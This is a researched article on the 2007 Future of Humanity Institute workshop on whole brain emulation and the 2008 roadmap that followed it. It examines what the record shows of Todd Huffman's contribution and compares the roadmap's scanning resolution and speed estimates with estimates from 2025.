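# Todd Huffman and the 2007 Oxford Workshop on Whole Brain Emulation

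## What were the 2007 workshop and the 2008 roadmap?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Science fiction usually calls it uploading. On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded two years earlier, held a workshop to work out what this would require. Todd Huffman, who later worked on automated brain scanning, took part. People in the field usually call the report that followed, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), the roadmap. Its first author, Anders Sandberg, was a researcher at the institute with a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

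### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can stand in for an old machine by reproducing what its processor and memory did, without having to reproduce its electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom used the word for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original, including the internal causes of its behaviour. They used "simulation" for a model that has only some of those properties and may match only the outward results.

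A footnote gives a stricter version. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably fail this test because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until the two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard. Real brains work despite considerable internal noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one course the original brain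 might have taken.

On this view, the builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they do not have to understand how a brain thinks. If some rhythm of firing across the brain matters for perception and arises from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if nobody knew to look for it. The two authors added that researchers would still need enough theory to tell which data matter and enough knowledge of high-level behaviour to test the result.

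Whole brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation: at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer details matter only through their effect on a few summary quantities. Physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following each atom, but they cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be severely limited or impossible if brains resemble the fluid in this respect. They expected the answer to come mainly from computational neuroscience and from trial and error with small pieces of nervous system.

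### Scanning, translation, simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three capabilities: scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning involves preserving the brain, cutting it into pieces that an instrument can take, tracking which nerve fibre on one cut face continues on the next, and imaging every piece. The images must be sharp enough, cover the entire brain and show whatever matters for function. Translation turns the images into a model. Software must align the images, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), identify cell types and estimate the numbers that a mathematical model of each part needs. In 2008 people still did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre of tissue. Simulation requires a computer with enough storage, internal bandwidth and processing power. It also requires a simulated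 or robotic body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement start to show mental deficits within days.

Chip makers would keep improving computers whether or not anyone wanted to emulate a brain, and the games industry would do the same for virtual environments. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning large volumes and inferring function from images needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast, because few researchers worked on them and there was little outside demand for them.

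### Why the first scans would destroy the brain

The roadmap concentrates on destructive scanning, in which a machine cuts up or otherwise destroys a dead, preserved brain in order to image it. The argument for this method consists mostly of objections to the alternatives.

A living brain is hard to scan because it moves. In cats, each pulse of arterial blood shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and each breath by 300 to 950, which is thousands of times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. The tissue can be still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time. A scanner outside the head would also have to work across more than 150 millimetres, without injuring the person with the energy it deposits or disturbing the mental state being recorded. Sandberg and Bostrom thought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was the only non-invasive method that could meet these conditions even in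 principle. But water molecules drift about inside living tissue, which blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, and synapses are far smaller than that. Each doubling of spatial resolution also cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight.

Two other routes were more speculative. Swarms of nanomachines might record a brain from inside, but one published design for the necessary communication network would take up about 41% of the brain's normal blood volume, and nobody knew how the machines and the tissue would interact. Engineers might instead replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts. That would mean scanning a living, changing organ while connecting seamlessly to it, and anyone with the technology to do this could already scan a brain by taking it apart.

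Using dead tissue avoids most of these difficulties. It can sit under a microscope for as long as the work takes, and it tolerates harsh chemicals and strong beams. The method had also had small successes, most notably with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose 302-neuron nervous system biologists had mapped from serial sections by 1986. But it loses the brain activity under way at the moment of preservation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulated person to have amnesia for the period just before the scan, but were reassured by patients who recover after near-drowning in cold water has temporarily stopped their brain activity. These recoveries are reasonable evidence that a person's memories and character do not depend on uninterrupted activity, but not that a given method of preservation keeps the structures that hold them.

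### The meeting

The institute invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain-scanning technology, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology to present their findings and discuss the problems and milestones ahead. Oxford University's notice of the event, the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop*, confirms the dates and host and lists the same fields except nanotechnology.

Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen workshop participants by name: John Fiala, Robert Freitas Jr, Robin Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth, Todd Huffman, Randal Koene, Eugene Leitl, Bruce McCormick, Ralph Merkle, Toby Ord, Peter Passaro, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel. Several had written about the subject years earlier. Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom call the first careful analysis of brain emulation, a 1989 technical report predicting that a full map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades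 away". Hanson, an economist, wrote in 1994 about how copyable minds would affect the economy, and Leitl sketched in 1995 how one might freeze a brain, divide it into blocks and scan them. McCormick had developed the knife-edge scanning microscope, which images tissue as a diamond knife slices it, and Hayworth was working on ATLUM, a Harvard machine that collects ultrathin brain sections on tape. McCormick died later in 2007, and the roadmap is dedicated to his memory.

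The organisers kept ethics, personal identity, theory of mind, and social and economic effects off the agenda. They considered these topics important but left them for later workshops, because they thought the discussions would go better with a fuller understanding of the brain.

Fiala introduced a scale of detail at the two-day workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopted it with some changes. From level 4 on, each level in the table adds finer physical detail to the levels before it.

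| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional modules, joined by wiring common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
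| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each part of the cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
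| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

After an informal poll of the participants, the authors concentrated on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 treats a neuron as a fairly simple unit that adds up the signals reaching it and fires a pulse when the total is high enough. The model mainly requires data on which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how those connections change with use. Level 5 adds the neuron's shape and electrical properties. The modeller divides the neuron into many small compartments and calculates the voltage in each from the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane. Level 6 adds chemistry by including the amount of each signalling substance and metabolite in each compartment.

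The choice of level matters a good deal for scanner design. Images of shape alone can provide a wiring diagram, but they mostly do not show channels and chemicals, and Sandberg and Bostrom left open how much about these could be inferred from shape. Computing demands rise steeply towards level 11. Less detailed levels require more theory, because a modeller who leaves out the molecules has to know what they contributed.

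### A statement nobody wanted to sign

Right after the meeting, Hanson described it in *Scientists as Parrots*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. By his account, about a dozen people attended, most of them scientists who scan and model brains. He found them professional, attentive to complications, and generally excited about the prospects for emulating large brain areas and eventually whole brains, in many animals and ultimately in humans. But when someone asked whether they would produce a consensus statement saying more precisely what they thought feasible and how fast they expected progress, the scientists worried about their funding. Their work was expensive, they usually described it to funding agencies in other terms, and they expected those agencies to react badly to the phrase "whole brain emulation". Hanson concluded that scientists, like the parrots of his title, repeat in public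 whatever they think funders want to hear. He wished for prediction markets that would show whether the funders' scepticism had any basis.

One of the organisers, almost certainly Bostrom, replied in the comments on *Scientists as Parrots*. The writer speaks for the people who had sent out the invitations, and another comment in the thread endorses "Nick's summary". (Nick Shackel was also a participant, but Bostrom ran the institute.) The organiser confirmed that the scientists were anxious about money and said they already had trouble funding such work under any label. Some of them thought that explaining the larger goal would help them, while others feared it would do harm. The organiser added that the workshop was meant to learn the state of the art and the rate of progress, as a basis for estimating how long emulation might take, if it ever became possible. It was not meant to promote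 the field or raise money for it.

The two accounts are compatible, and the second is probably the better guide to the range of opinion in the room, since Hanson was also making a case for prediction markets. Neither attributes a view to a named scientist. Sandberg (2024), one of the hosts, later described the meeting's purpose a little differently, calling it a "field building exercise" in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute. He may have been judging what the meeting led to more than what the organisers intended.

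### How the report came together

With no consensus statement, the roadmap speaks for its two authors. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that they combined an earlier whitepaper, which had circulated among the participants, with additions that participants suggested before, during and after the workshop. Part of the text is therefore older than the meeting, and part came in over the following months. A notice dated 29 October 2008, IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), announced the report as just published. (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom also founded and chaired.)

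*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) asks readers to treat it "only as a first draft". It follows a rule from the writer Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its unproven assumptions and experiments that could settle them. The roadmap therefore includes a long list of uncertainties and a sequence of milestones that runs from simple organisms such as *C. elegans* through insects or snails, mice and larger mammals to humans. A second workshop met in Oxfordshire in May 2023. Its report, the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), opens with the organisers' remark that they knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the subject since 2008.

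Later descriptions give the participants a larger share in the writing. *Oxford Roadmap Review*, an announcement from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, describes the roadmap as the workshop's "edited output". Elsewhere Carboncopies calls it a compilation of articles contributed by the participants and lists all thirteen. The report does not support this. Sandberg and Bostrom thank the thirteen for comments and for helping to "extend and improve" the paper, and they credit individuals only occasionally: Fiala for the levels, Freitas for several suggestions about nanotechnology and the movement of chemicals between cells, and Hayworth for the text of a passage on cutting tissue with an ion beam. Some participants evidently supplied finished prose, while others may only have commented on a draft, and the acknowledgements do not distinguish between them.

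## What does the record show about Todd Huffman's part?

Huffman's name appears once in the roadmap's 130 pages, in the acknowledgements, where Sandberg and Bostrom thank him along with the other workshop participants. They give no affiliation for anyone on the list. This is the only firm evidence about his contribution, and it shows that he attended and that Sandberg and Bostrom thought he had helped. How much he helped, and whether he wrote any of the report, is unknown.

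### The other credits

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* is more specific about what some other people contributed. It credits Fiala with the scale of levels and with the view that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is particular to one brain, and probably level 6 to capture everything that ion channels and signalling chemicals contribute. It even credits Mikael Djurfeldt, who is not on the list of participants, with reporting how long one simulation took to run. If Huffman had supplied a distinct idea or passage, one might expect a similar note.

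That expectation is weak, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not give credit consistently. They credited Hayworth in a note for the text of a few paragraphs on the ion beam microscope, but included no such note for the following pages on ATLUM and its rivals, which argue for Hayworth's own machine in much the same style.

Sandberg and Bostrom's reference list includes work by nine of the thirteen participants (Fiala, Freitas, Hanson, Hayworth, Koene, Leitl, McCormick, Merkle and Ord), but nothing by Huffman, Passaro, Roache or Shackel. Huffman's views also can't be identified from the informal poll on the level of detail. Two participants had more faith than the rest in high-level models, and two thought that an early emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't name any of the four.

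It is unclear whether Huffman gave a presentation. A programme or a set of slides would help settle this. In the comments on *Scientists as Parrots*, the organiser wrote that the institute would try to make the presentations available, but none seem to be public. The Oxford Martin School notice does not list the speakers, and Hanson described the people in the room without naming them.

Carboncopies describes the roadmap as a compilation of participants' articles, which would make Huffman the author of one of them, but it probably mistook the people thanked in the acknowledgements for authors. Carboncopies may have had firsthand knowledge, since Randal Koene attended the workshop in 2007 and the Foresight Institute gives Carboncopies as his affiliation in 2023. However, the roadmap has no chapter bylines, and Carboncopies' list of contributors matches the acknowledgements. Both give the same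 thirteen names in the same order, with the first ten in alphabetical order and the last three (Koene, Freitas and Roache) not. The only difference is the spelling of Koene's first name. If Carboncopies did copy the acknowledgements, its description adds nothing to what Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about Huffman.

### What he could have brought

Two parts of Huffman's background, cryonics and the knife-edge scanning microscope, bear on the roadmap. According to Wikipedia's article *Todd Huffman*, he earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience from California State University, Long Beach, in 2003 and a master's in computational biosciences from Arizona State University in 2006. At Long Beach he became interested in cryopreservation, the cooling of a body or brain to a temperature at which decay practically stops. He worked for Alcor, an American foundation that cryopreserves people who have legally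 died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, published an interview with him as a research assistant in 2003 and a report he wrote with Tanya Jones on one of the foundation's patients in 2004.

He also co-wrote a June 2004 paper, *The arrest of biological time as a bridge to engineered negligible senescence*. "Engineered negligible senescence" means medicine that would repair the damage of ageing, and the bridge is cryopreservation, a way of waiting for that medicine. The scientific video publisher JoVE lists the paper on its author page for Huffman. That page appears to collect papers by name alone and may mix up different people, but this paper fits his work at Alcor.

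The other relevant item on the JoVE page is a 2011 paper about an atlas of the mouse brain made with the knife-edge microscope. Huffman, one of its nine authors, was at 3Scan, a company that set out to commercialise the microscope. Six of the others were at Texas A&M and two were at other universities.

It is less clear when he started working with the microscope. He was already setting up 3Scan in 2009. A note in *Todd Huffman* quotes a biography from Singularity University, a Californian education company, which states that he "worked with the late Bruce McCormick". McCormick died in 2007, so if this is literally true, they worked together that year or earlier, quite possibly before the workshop. But the biography gives no date, the quotation comes from a copy online ten years later, and "worked with" is a loose phrase. A short profile, the Foresight Institute's *Todd Huffman*, mentions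 training in neuroscience, business and computer science but does not cover 2007. His affiliation in May of that year is unknown. He could have come to Oxford through Alcor, through McCormick's group or independently.

In both fields, there is better evidence that another participant influenced the report than that Huffman did. Merkle had published an article in *Cryonics* in 1994 on repairing preserved brains, and Leitl's 1995 sketch of an emulation procedure began with a frozen brain. Sandberg and Bostrom cite both, so they could have mentioned the possibility of scanning cryogenically preserved tissue without Huffman suggesting it.

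The case for caution is stronger with the microscope, since McCormick, who had developed it, was at the workshop. Sandberg and Bostrom cite eight works on the instrument or on processing its images. McCormick is an author of seven of them, and Huffman of none. They credit their pictures of the machine and its output to the Brain Networks Laboratory at Texas A&M. Three of the eight works date from 2008, after McCormick's death. Huffman could have told Sandberg and Bostrom about these later works, but so could anyone in the laboratory, or they could have found them through an ordinary literature search.

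### The 2009 talk

Huffman's fullest known statement about the roadmap is a talk he gave in 2009 at the H+ Summit, a conference for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The talk survives in an informal transcript with many errors, such as "allusions" for "illusions" and a wrong name for Texas A&M, so no argument should depend on its exact wording.

Huffman told his audience that Sandberg had put the roadmap together, and strongly recommended it. He thought it laid out the assumptions behind emulation well. He also called emulation the end goal of neuroscience, much as Sandberg and Bostrom called it the logical endpoint of computational neuroscience. In the transcript, he never mentions the Oxford workshop or having helped with the roadmap.

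He then went through the division of the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Huffman was interested in scanning and in about half of translation, meaning the processing of tissue into a database, and said he was "no good at any of that other stuff". If his interests were the same two years earlier, any comments he made on the draft probably concerned the chapters on scanning and image processing, though this is only a guess.

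Huffman appears to depart from the roadmap on which scales an emulation must include. He said that thought happens at many scales and that an emulation must therefore work at all of them, from molecules up to whole systems. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation assumption is that builders can model the brain at some intermediate level and summarise whatever lies below it. Taken literally, Huffman's claim would require a molecular model of the entire brain. He may only have meant that researchers have to study all the scales before they can choose one, or the transcript of his remarks may be garbled.

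Huffman said "we" when he described how the roadmap deals with the levels of simulation, showed a diagram of the necessary steps, and gave "estimates for how long it would take to scan in a human brain". This does not show that he had a larger part in the report, such as drawing the diagram or calculating the estimates. He may have meant the people who worked on the roadmap, his colleagues at the time or the field in general. He evidently used the word for any project he felt part of, since he also said "we" about the basic design of the knife-edge microscope, on which McCormick had published in 2002, when Huffman was still an undergraduate.

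The estimate he gave was that the most detailed scan, at the level of molecules, would come around 2070. He considered this a very long time even by the standards of optimistic transhumanists. Sandberg and Bostrom make no such forecast for scanning. They do discuss taking a brain apart molecule by molecule, but they found the prospects hard to evaluate because nobody had proposed a detailed design for the device. The closest date in their report is 2069, and it concerns computer memory. A model that tracks every molecule in a brain would have to store about 10²⁵ molecules at 31 bytes each, for type, position, velocity and state, which comes to 3.1 × 10¹⁴ terabytes. The authors expected a million dollars to buy roughly 10⁴ terabytes in 2019, and ten times as much every 4.8 years after that. The requirement is about 10.5 powers of ten larger, so:

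2019 + 10.5 × 4.8 ≈ 2069

A budget of a billion dollars would bring the date forward by 14.4 years. The report also contains the year 2068, but as an estimate of when a million dollars' worth of ordinary computers could run a level 5 model, which does not track molecules. Huffman most likely rounded 2069 to 2070, and either he or the transcriber substituted scanning for storage. The substitution makes some sense, since a molecular scan has to be stored. He and his colleagues could also have made their own estimate, though no trace of one is known.

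Most of Huffman's talk was about instruments. He showed images of mouse tissue from the knife-edge microscope: Purkinje cells with branches in flat parallel fans, cortical neurons with long fibres running side by side, and the major blood vessels of a whole brain. The purpose was to trace long-range connections through large volumes. The Golgi stain in these samples colours only about 1% of the neurons, which makes them easy to follow but leaves out the rest. Huffman, who was founding a company to sell the microscope's services, said it "doesn't see enough biology to do an accurate emulation".

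Sandberg and Bostrom had been more hopeful the year before, expecting that either the knife-edge microscope or ATLUM could soon yield a detailed connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. A connectome is much less than an emulation, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other. But a method that shows one neuron in a hundred cannot produce a complete wiring diagram. Huffman is an unlikely source for their statement, unless he had changed his mind in the meantime.

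Huffman expected more from electron microscopy. He called Winfried Denk's group in Germany the leader of the field. That group images the face of a tissue block and then slices off the top layer. For the long run he preferred ATLUM, because its slices stay on tape and a laboratory can share them among many microscopes. He also expected the chip industry to push for faster electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same points in the pages of the roadmap that favour ATLUM, Hayworth's machine. Hayworth was evidently in the audience, because Huffman invited "Ken", the inventor of ATLUM, to interrupt him, and the two planned a lunchtime session together. These ideas probably passed from Hayworth or the roadmap to Huffman, so the overlap is no sign that he contributed them to the roadmap.

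One idea in the talk does seem to be his own. Huffman proposed estimating the numbers a model needs, such as how strongly one cell affects another, from the positions of mitochondria, the structures that produce ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell's energy. He argued that a neuron cannot direct ATP to a particular place, so it has to move mitochondria to where it needs energy, which it does within about five minutes in response to learning. Mitochondria are easy to see in electron microscope images, so researchers could see where a neuron had been using energy and use a model of its metabolism to estimate the missing numbers. He presented this as a possible path to a simulation, but said it would fall short of emulation.

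Sandberg and Bostrom report two findings that suggest how hard the last step would be. Some synapses are "silent" until stimulation activates them, and these look the same as active ones in electron micrographs. Researchers who fitted models to real neurons found that quite different combinations of electrical properties could produce the same activity, though each combination had to be fairly precise to work. A map of energy use would narrow the choice, but many combinations could presumably use the same amount of energy.

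Sandberg and Bostrom don't mention mitochondria in the roadmap, although they call estimating parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. They list many possible clues, including the shape of synapses, the size of the vesicles inside them and the genes a cell expresses. Huffman may have thought of mitochondria only after 2008, or he may have raised the idea in Oxford and failed to persuade them.

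## What scanning resolution and speed did the roadmap call for?

The roadmap called for a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres per voxel, the smallest block of volume that a scan records. It set no required speed, but Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a thousand advanced electron microscopes could image a human brain in just under four years. The resolution figure has held up well, but the four-year estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, and estimates from 2025 are much longer.

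The voxel size came from the same informal poll that pointed to levels 4 to 6. Sandberg and Bostrom don't give individual votes or say how many people answered. Even the two participants who thought an early emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9 believed that a mature one could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Some participants were stricter than Fiala about what it takes to capture one particular brain and wanted at least level 5.

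The agreed resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres is not quite enough for all the agreed levels. Sandberg and Bostrom thought existing microscopes already saw finely enough for level 5. For anything more detailed, they thought sharper images would help little and researchers would instead need ways to map proteins and other chemicals. That applies to level 6, which includes chemistry, so the figure is best read as a requirement for capturing the brain's shape and wiring.

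### Why 5 nanometres

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide or less, as are the necks of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. At 5 nanometres per pixel, a 50-nanometre fibre is about ten pixels wide, enough to see its outline and follow it from one image to the next. Resolution is coarser in the third dimension because it is set by the thickness of the slices, which was typically 50 nanometres in studies that traced neurons. Slices of this thickness work best for fibres that cross them. A fibre that runs along a slice may be no thicker than the slice itself, which makes it harder to separate from its neighbours above and below.

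In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) assumed that software and human tracers can follow neurons in voxels smaller than 18 nanometres on each side, or smaller than 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres. (Huffman and Koene had both attended the Oxford workshop.) *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 20 nanometres as the usual requirement. The upper limits in the first paper allow voxels about five or six times the volume of the roadmap's, so the 2007 participants were somewhat strict. But the largest recent electron microscope datasets use voxels of about 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, slightly finer than the roadmap's. Collins and colleagues also warn that voxel size is a best-case measure of resolution, and that tracing depends on contrast, even staining and not losing slices.

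### The knife-edge microscope

McCormick's knife-edge scanning microscope cuts and photographs tissue in one movement. Laboratory staff first stain the tissue and set it in plastic. A diamond knife and a microscope then travel together across the block, shaving off a slice half a micrometre thick. Light shines through the knife into the slice as it comes away, and the microscope records one line of pixels at the cutting edge. As the knife advances, these lines form an image of the slice, and the stacked images of successive slices form a three-dimensional volume.

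The instrument resolves 0.3 micrometres within each slice and records up to 200 million pixels a second. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to scan a cubic centimetre, roughly the volume of a mouse brain, in a hundred hours. A cubic centimetre contains about 2.2 × 10¹³ voxels at this resolution, so the instrument would average some 60 million a second, less than a third of its peak rate. The difference seems a reasonable allowance for the time it spends not recording. In his 2009 talk, Huffman said the same volume would take about three days, which roughly agrees.

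The speed comes from the size of the voxels:

(300 × 300 × 500) / (5 × 5 × 50) = 45,000,000 / 1,250 = 36,000

Each voxel from the knife-edge microscope has 36,000 times the volume of a voxel at the required resolution. The thinnest axons are a sixth as wide as one of the microscope's pixels, so several can blur together in a single pixel. Better lenses could not achieve the required resolution, because the wavelength of light limits ordinary optical microscopes to about 0.2 micrometres.

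This is a further reason to doubt the roadmap's claim that the knife-edge microscope or ATLUM could soon yield a detailed connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to include "the exact interconnections of cortical minicolumns", which are narrow vertical groups of neurons. By the roadmap's own standard, the knife-edge microscope cannot show these interconnections. Perhaps they had in mind a rougher map of which columns send fibres to which, but such a map would not be "exact". Just before the claim, they suggested a more modest use for low-resolution methods, which was to practise managing large datasets and to test tracing software.

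### ATLUM

ATLUM does have the resolution, because it cuts slices for a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds up an image point by point. An operator fixes a piece of tissue, typically 1 to 2 millimetres wide, 10 long and 0.5 deep, to a steel axle. The axle turns continuously, and a diamond knife takes off one slice per turn, as on a lathe. Sensors keep the knife within about 10 nanometres of its intended position, so the slices can be less than 40 nanometres thick.

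Each slice floats onto a small water bath behind the knife, where a moving Mylar tape picks it up. The tape catches the front of the slice while the knife is still cutting the back, so the machine never loses hold of it. Previously, technicians had to scoop up floating slices by hand with an eyelash. Once the slices are collected, staff stain the tape with heavy metals and put it under the electron microscope, which resolves details smaller than 5 nanometres.

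Block-face machines like those of Denk's group were more reliable because nobody had to handle fragile slices, but they destroyed each layer after imaging it once. Slices on tape can be imaged repeatedly.

### From ten cubic millimetres to a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom compared the machines on a block of 10 cubic millimetres. They had a particular experiment in mind: finding the circuit that makes cells in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey respond to lines at a certain angle. It would involve tracing parts of over a hundred neurons and thousands of synapses. At the required resolution, the block contains

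10¹⁹ nm³ / 1,250 nm³ = 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels.

Machines that image the block face managed about 100,000 voxels a second, because staff could stain the solid block only lightly and a faint image takes longer to record. At that rate the job takes 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years. Slices from ATLUM take up more stain, which allowed about a million voxels a second and cuts the time to about 250 years. (The roadmap rounds these to 2,000 and 200.)

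Neither is practical, but the tape makes selective imaging possible. ATLUM could slice the block in about three months. Researchers could then survey all the slices coarsely in a few days, pick a neuron, and take detailed images only along its path. If they needed only a thousandth of the volume in detail, the imaging time would fall from 250 years to three months. The roadmap's claim about near-term connectomes is therefore more defensible for ATLUM, provided it refers to selected circuits, because one such microscope would have taken over 12,000 years to image an entire mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres in detail.

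Huffman gave similar figures in 2009. According to the transcript, slicing "one mm", presumably a cubic millimetre, took about a week, and imaging the slices took about a decade. At the roadmap's rates, slicing would take nine days and imaging 25 years. Huffman hoped that microscopes about to reach the market would be around a thousand times faster, which would cut his imaging time from a decade to about four days.

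Sandberg and Bostrom expected the same speed-up. Chip makers were developing machines that used many electron beams at once to draw finer circuits, and such a machine could be adapted to take images. The two authors thought a microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels a second, was achievable within ten years. From this they built a very tentative scenario for a human brain:

- A thousand machines like ATLUM, each cutting ten times faster than the prototype, slice the brain in 3.5 years.
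- The slices contain 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, but only a tenth of them, 1.1 × 10²⁰, need detailed imaging. Coarser images are enough for places such as the interiors of cell bodies and the large fibre tracts.
- A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each record 10¹² voxels a second and finish in 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, about 3.5 years.

The estimate depends most on the figure of one tenth, for which Sandberg and Bostrom give no calculation. Without it, the imaging would take 35 years. The estimate also leaves out the time for the coarse images and assumes that the microscopes never stop.

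A few pages later the roadmap gives the size of a whole-brain scan as 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels instead of 1.1 × 10²¹, without explaining the difference. At 1,250 cubic nanometres per voxel, the smaller number corresponds to a brain of 1,375 cubic centimetres and the larger to one of 1,750. Zanichelli and colleagues put the human brain at roughly 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so the smaller number is more plausible. The larger one would lengthen the imaging from 3.5 years to 4.4.

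### The same estimates in 2025

The thousand-beam microscope did not arrive within ten years. The manufacturer Zeiss had a 61-beam instrument by 2015, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe 91 beams as the state of the art. Each beam scans about 40 million voxels a second, much faster than Sandberg and Bostrom expected, so the 91-beam microscope reaches 3.6 billion in short bursts. Downtime and sample changes reduce the rate to between 100 and 200 million, a tenth to a fifth of the billion a second in the roadmap's scenario.

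Twenty of these microscopes, each imaging 200 million voxels a second, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, compared with 3,500 in the roadmap. Nearly all of the gap arises because the newer estimate has the microscopes image everything in detail, which multiplies the work by ten, and implies a speed of about 130 million voxels a second per machine, which is about eight times slower than in the roadmap.

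Collins and colleagues asked how long a scan would take with $100 million worth of microscopes. They used speeds from published work, including electron microscope studies by Yin and colleagues, Shapson-Coe and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues. They also considered light microscopes combined with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light can show finer detail. The fastest light microscope they considered was built by Wang and colleagues.

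| Study | Voxel size (nm) | Cost per microscope | Mouse brain for $100 million | Human brain for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 4 × 4 × 40 | $250,000 | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues (61 beams) | 4 × 4 × 33 | $4 million | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | $500,000 | 0.69 years | 1,667 years |
| Wang and colleagues, with 4.5-fold expansion | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | $300,000 | 0.014 years | 34 years |

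The figures for Zheng and colleagues look too favourable. That group estimated that four of its microscopes, running 65% of the time, would image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, which is about 0.2 cubic millimetres a month per microscope. Collins and colleagues used 0.3, which fits microscopes running without a break. With the downtime included, imaging a mouse brain would take about a year and a human brain about 2,400 years.

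Even so, scanning has improved a lot since 2008. At the slower rate, those four microscopes would scan the roadmap's 10-cubic-millimetre block in about a year, with finer voxels and without skipping anything. By 2025, though, the largest block anyone had densely reconstructed was about one cubic millimetre, and projects then under way were aiming for ten.

The multi-beam microscope that Sandberg and Bostrom were counting on offers the worst value for money. Yin and Zheng used cheaper transmission microscopes, which send electrons through a slice and capture many pixels at once with a camera. Sandberg and Bostrom knew of this advantage but doubted that the method could handle large volumes, because the slices sat on fragile grids that people had to load by hand. They briefly suggested that a machine like ATLUM might collect slices on slotted tape. A tape system called GridTape has since made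 automatic collection work for transmission microscopes.

GridTape cuts about 0.16 cubic millimetres a day, slightly more than ATLUM's 0.11. Collins and colleagues calculated that a wider knife could raise this to about 1.4. At that rate, 200 machines would slice a human brain in 11.4 years, and a thousand would take 2.3 years. The tenfold increase in cutting speed that the roadmap assumed therefore now looks reasonable.

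The last row of the table is the most encouraging and the least certain. Wang and colleagues imaged part of a mouse brain at twofold expansion, but the resolution was too coarse to reconstruct some synapses. The calculation for 4.5-fold expansion is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown how to divide a large brain for this method without losing tissue. Collins and colleagues thought a human connectome might be feasible this way in roughly 25 to 50 years, but called this highly uncertain. They considered it unlikely for a very long time with electron microscopes.

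### What would hold emulation back

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that how quickly emulation arrives depends on which capability matures last. If it is throughput, the amount of tissue that scanners can process in a given time, the remaining work is to build more machines, so funding from governments and investors largely determines the pace. If it is resolution, image interpretation or the modelling of neurons, emulation could come as a surprise. Computers and scanners would keep improving in the meantime, so once someone solved the missing problem, even a small project might move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans, leaving society little time to prepare.

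The second scenario requires scanning to be fast enough already. Better resolution alone would not reduce the 10²¹ voxels to be scanned. The two authors also believed that existing microscopes had sufficient resolution for level 5, so they had little reason to expect a surprise from improved resolution. They named computing power and funding for large scanning and processing facilities as the most likely obstacles, which points to the first scenario.

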